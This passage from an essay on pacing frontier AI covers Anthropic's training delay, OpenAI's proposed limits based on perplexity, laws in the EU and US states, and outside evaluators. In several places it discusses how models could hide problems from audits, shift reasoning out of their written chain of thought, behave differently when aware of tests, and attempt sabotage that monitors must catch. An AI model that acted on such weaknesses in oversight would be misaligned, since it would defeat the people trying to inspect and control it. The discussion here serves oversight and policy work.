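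Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, repeats that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Anthropic's promise to stop depends on its ability to recognise an unsafe model, and the audits and inspections so far give it no reliable way to do that when the model hides the problem.

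### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

The second essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic says no incident prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

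Much of the work planned for those weeks concerns security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting a significant new training algorithm, Anthropic will also assess whether people could still monitor the resulting model, a step that bears directly on understanding. This review might catch a design that moves reasoning from the written chain of thought into the activations, before anyone trains a large model with it.

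Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research on making future models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Researchers could therefore use the model to study its own activations before anyone uses it to help build a successor.

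METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If staff had no AI help for 14 days, they would make about as much progress as they normally make in seven. As a rough estimate, each wait therefore sets Anthropic back by at most about a week, and probably much less, because staff can go on using older models. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which by the same reasoning would set developers back by at most 30 to 45 days per model.

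Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research. That is hard to decide because a method for finding wasted computation inside a model could serve safety research or help make the model more efficient.

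Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing, offers some corroboration for the delay. In it, the company had already told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also listed the delay among its business risks, which suggests that it expected the delay to do its business some harm.

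### What six weeks buys

Researchers often measure the capability of agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows over a delay of t days by a factor of

2^(t/122)

Over six weeks, the length of the tasks an agent could manage would increase by 27%, for example from 20 hours to about 25 hours.

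| Length of delay | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% |
| Six weeks | 27% |
| 60–90 days | 41–67% |
| One year | Eightfold |
| Two years | 64-fold |

The table shows how far capabilities would have advanced if work had continued at the usual rate. A company that delays one training run may still make some of that progress. Its staff can keep improving existing models through post-training, and a run that begins in January can use ideas and computers that were not available in November. Anthropic's delay also doesn't slow other companies.

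The 27% figure doesn't measure progress in interpretability, which has no equivalent of task length and no steady rate of growth. Suppose a method detects half of the planted faults in a standard set of models. For the same growth in task length, six more weeks might raise that to 51% if researchers spent the time ruling out ideas that didn't work, raise it to 70% if somebody found a better way to read activations, or leave it at 50% if everyone was busy fixing security holes.

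More staff would help with some of this work. A hundred people working for six weeks put in about 12 years of labour, enough to check thousands of labels or trace many circuits. But nobody knows how much labour it would take to show that a network contains no mechanism for deception, or whether that is possible. Six weeks is most useful when a team has a specific question, such as whether a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, and a tool that can answer it.

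### A limit based on perplexity

A fixed delay ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed stopping at a level of capability instead and going further only when monitoring has improved. He had argued in September that confidence in monitoring would increasingly determine how fast AI could progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested a way to measure where the limits should be.

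Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers calculate it from the −log p penalty used in pre-training, whose average over N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, the average penalty, and lower is better. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the average penalty is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

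OpenAI published L, which it calls log-perplexity, for its models since GPT-3.5. It tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The probabilities in this table assume natural logarithms, and the last column is based on The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

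| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

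Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of auditing models for misalignment to work less well as models become more aware of tests. He warns that AI systems could start to produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

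He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models, such as a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. They would then set another limit.

Pachocki's proposal comes closer than Amodei's fixed waiting periods to making progress depend on understanding. But he did not say what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. A usable milestone might require a monitor to catch 95% of sabotage attempts by models that write down none of their reasoning, while wrongly flagging fewer than one harmless action in 1,000. Developers would still have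 to decide whose models to test the monitor on, since planted faults can be much easier to find than natural ones.

Perplexity also has weaknesses as a limit, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. It measures pre-training and misses the gains from letting a model reason before it answers. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. A company that reached the limit could stop pre-training and keep making its models more capable with reinforcement learning.

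Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 80. If one cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their averages are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second looks less capable. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes would remove this difference. Microsoft could avoid the problem because its MAI-2 Base model cuts text the same way as OpenAI's models, and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

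Even scores from the same company can mislead. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve reflects how the company measured it. The lowest possible score is also unknown. Mint's *Explained* reports that as models approach it, ever smaller changes in perplexity could represent ever larger gains in ability. That would make it hard to decide how far apart to set the later limits.

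Despite these problems, publishing the figures was useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many ways of pacing development and hoped other companies would do the same. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores, but notes that securities rules may make this difficult until mid-December, following its listing.

### What laws and the White House accord require

Existing laws require developers to do a good deal of testing and reporting, but none of the three described here requires them to explain what happens inside a model.

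The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce the major risks. They must also document their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code. The Act requires developers' tests to reflect the state of the art, so regulators could expect developers to inspect activations if reliable methods became standard.

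A separate part of the Act comes closer to requiring understanding. Under it, AI systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring and credit must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A bank might satisfy them with clear instructions and reasons for individual decisions, without explaining the network as a whole.

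California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law doesn't require an outside audit or prescribe particular tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks and incident reports.

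A company can comply with a disclosure law while promising very little. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Calvin complains that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this too as flexibility. Publishing a framework still has some value, because outsiders can see what is missing and a company that breaks its own rules may face penalties.

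The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures even if those procedures did not require it to explain the model.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. Under his November proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block training or internal deployment as well as release. Companies could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, described several versions of such a scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to stop when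 tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's delay resembles the voluntary version, and Amodei's proposal resembles the legal one.

Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and says that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from being sued. A federal law that overrode California's and New York's rules would give researchers more time to inspect models only if its own requirements were stronger.

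### Letting outsiders look inside

Even under a strong testing law, what testers can find depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers will miss too much. White-box access would let them retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and calculate which small changes to a prompt would push it towards a harmful answer. They also need information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

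Developers worry that such access would leak their most valuable secrets. The paper's suggestions for reducing this risk include letting auditors work on the company's premises, or giving them an interface that lets them run white-box experiments but not copy the parameters. In principle, an auditor without a copy of the model could then check whether suppressing its test awareness makes it misbehave.

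In the 2026 version of outside access, proposed by Amodei, embedded evaluators would work inside a company permanently, with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. They would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them. METR began working with Anthropic in this way in October, and OpenAI has committed to the same arrangement.

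Such evaluators could help verify pauses. An evaluator who can read internal plans and computing records can see when training starts and what staff use a new model for during the 14-day wait. But building access doesn't necessarily include the computing power and permission to run experiments on a model's activations. Without those, an evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had inspected a model, but not that its conclusion was right.

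Mowshowitz says that companies have not yet given the full employee-like access they promised, because they also have intellectual property to protect. METR's published assessment of Anthropic's AI research shows the same conflict, since much of its most informative evidence is redacted. Anthropic has proposed federal legislation, described by The Decoder, that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. These measures would make evaluators more independent, but a law would also need to specify what access to models they must have.

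### Whether a delay only helps rivals

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival will use the time to catch up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. If neither government wants to slow down, a careful company that does so could lose its influence without making anyone safer.

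Amodei replies that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can protect this lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. American models are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead. His reply is convincing for a delay of this length, provided other American companies also wait or the leading company can tolerate falling behind them for a while.

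It is much less convincing for the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. A one-year delay would use up the United States' whole lead, and a two-year delay would leave it behind China unless China slowed down too. The longer delay therefore depends on his third step, international agreement, which he considers harder to achieve. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is far from an agreement to limit training.

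A related argument is that the world needs more capable AI for defence, for instance to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), calls this the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly, but he says it must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument also depends on the defending model being trustworthy, and interpretability research is trying to determine whether it is. A company could use existing models for defence while it waited, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to defensive work.

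Others object to letting companies decide the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, but differs from these critics in wanting companies to set standards together until a law passes. OpenAI has also said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and promote international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

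### Rules without an agreed standard

Amodei thought in 2025 that it was too early to require "brain scans" of AI models by law. The field still has no inspection method with a known error rate on naturally occurring faults, so there would be no agreed way to test whether developers had complied with a law requiring them to "understand" their models. A company might satisfy such a law with a large collection of labelled neurons that revealed nothing about how the model would behave.

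Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, offered a partial answer to this kind of problem in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He accepted that premature rules could be badly designed, but warned that a mature science of AI risk might take decades. He proposed that AI companies adopt rough safety practices and improve them as they learn, as software companies do with early products. Policymakers could encourage this without fixing the details in law.

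For interpretability, this suggests a modest rule that governments could write now. Before internal deployment, a developer would have to run the best available white-box tests, publish how often the tests miss planted faults and raise false alarms, and let an outside evaluator repeat them. The developer would not have to claim to understand the model. Regulators could raise the requirements as the methods improved, and the published error rates would show whether a delay had produced better inspections.

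Frequent revision can also weaken a policy. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rough early commitment, several times, and one revision removed the promise to pause. Karnofsky recommends judging companies partly by whether they list the open questions in their policies and eventually resolve them. By that measure, a company that drops a commitment because it is too burdensome has made less progress than one that replaces it with a better test.
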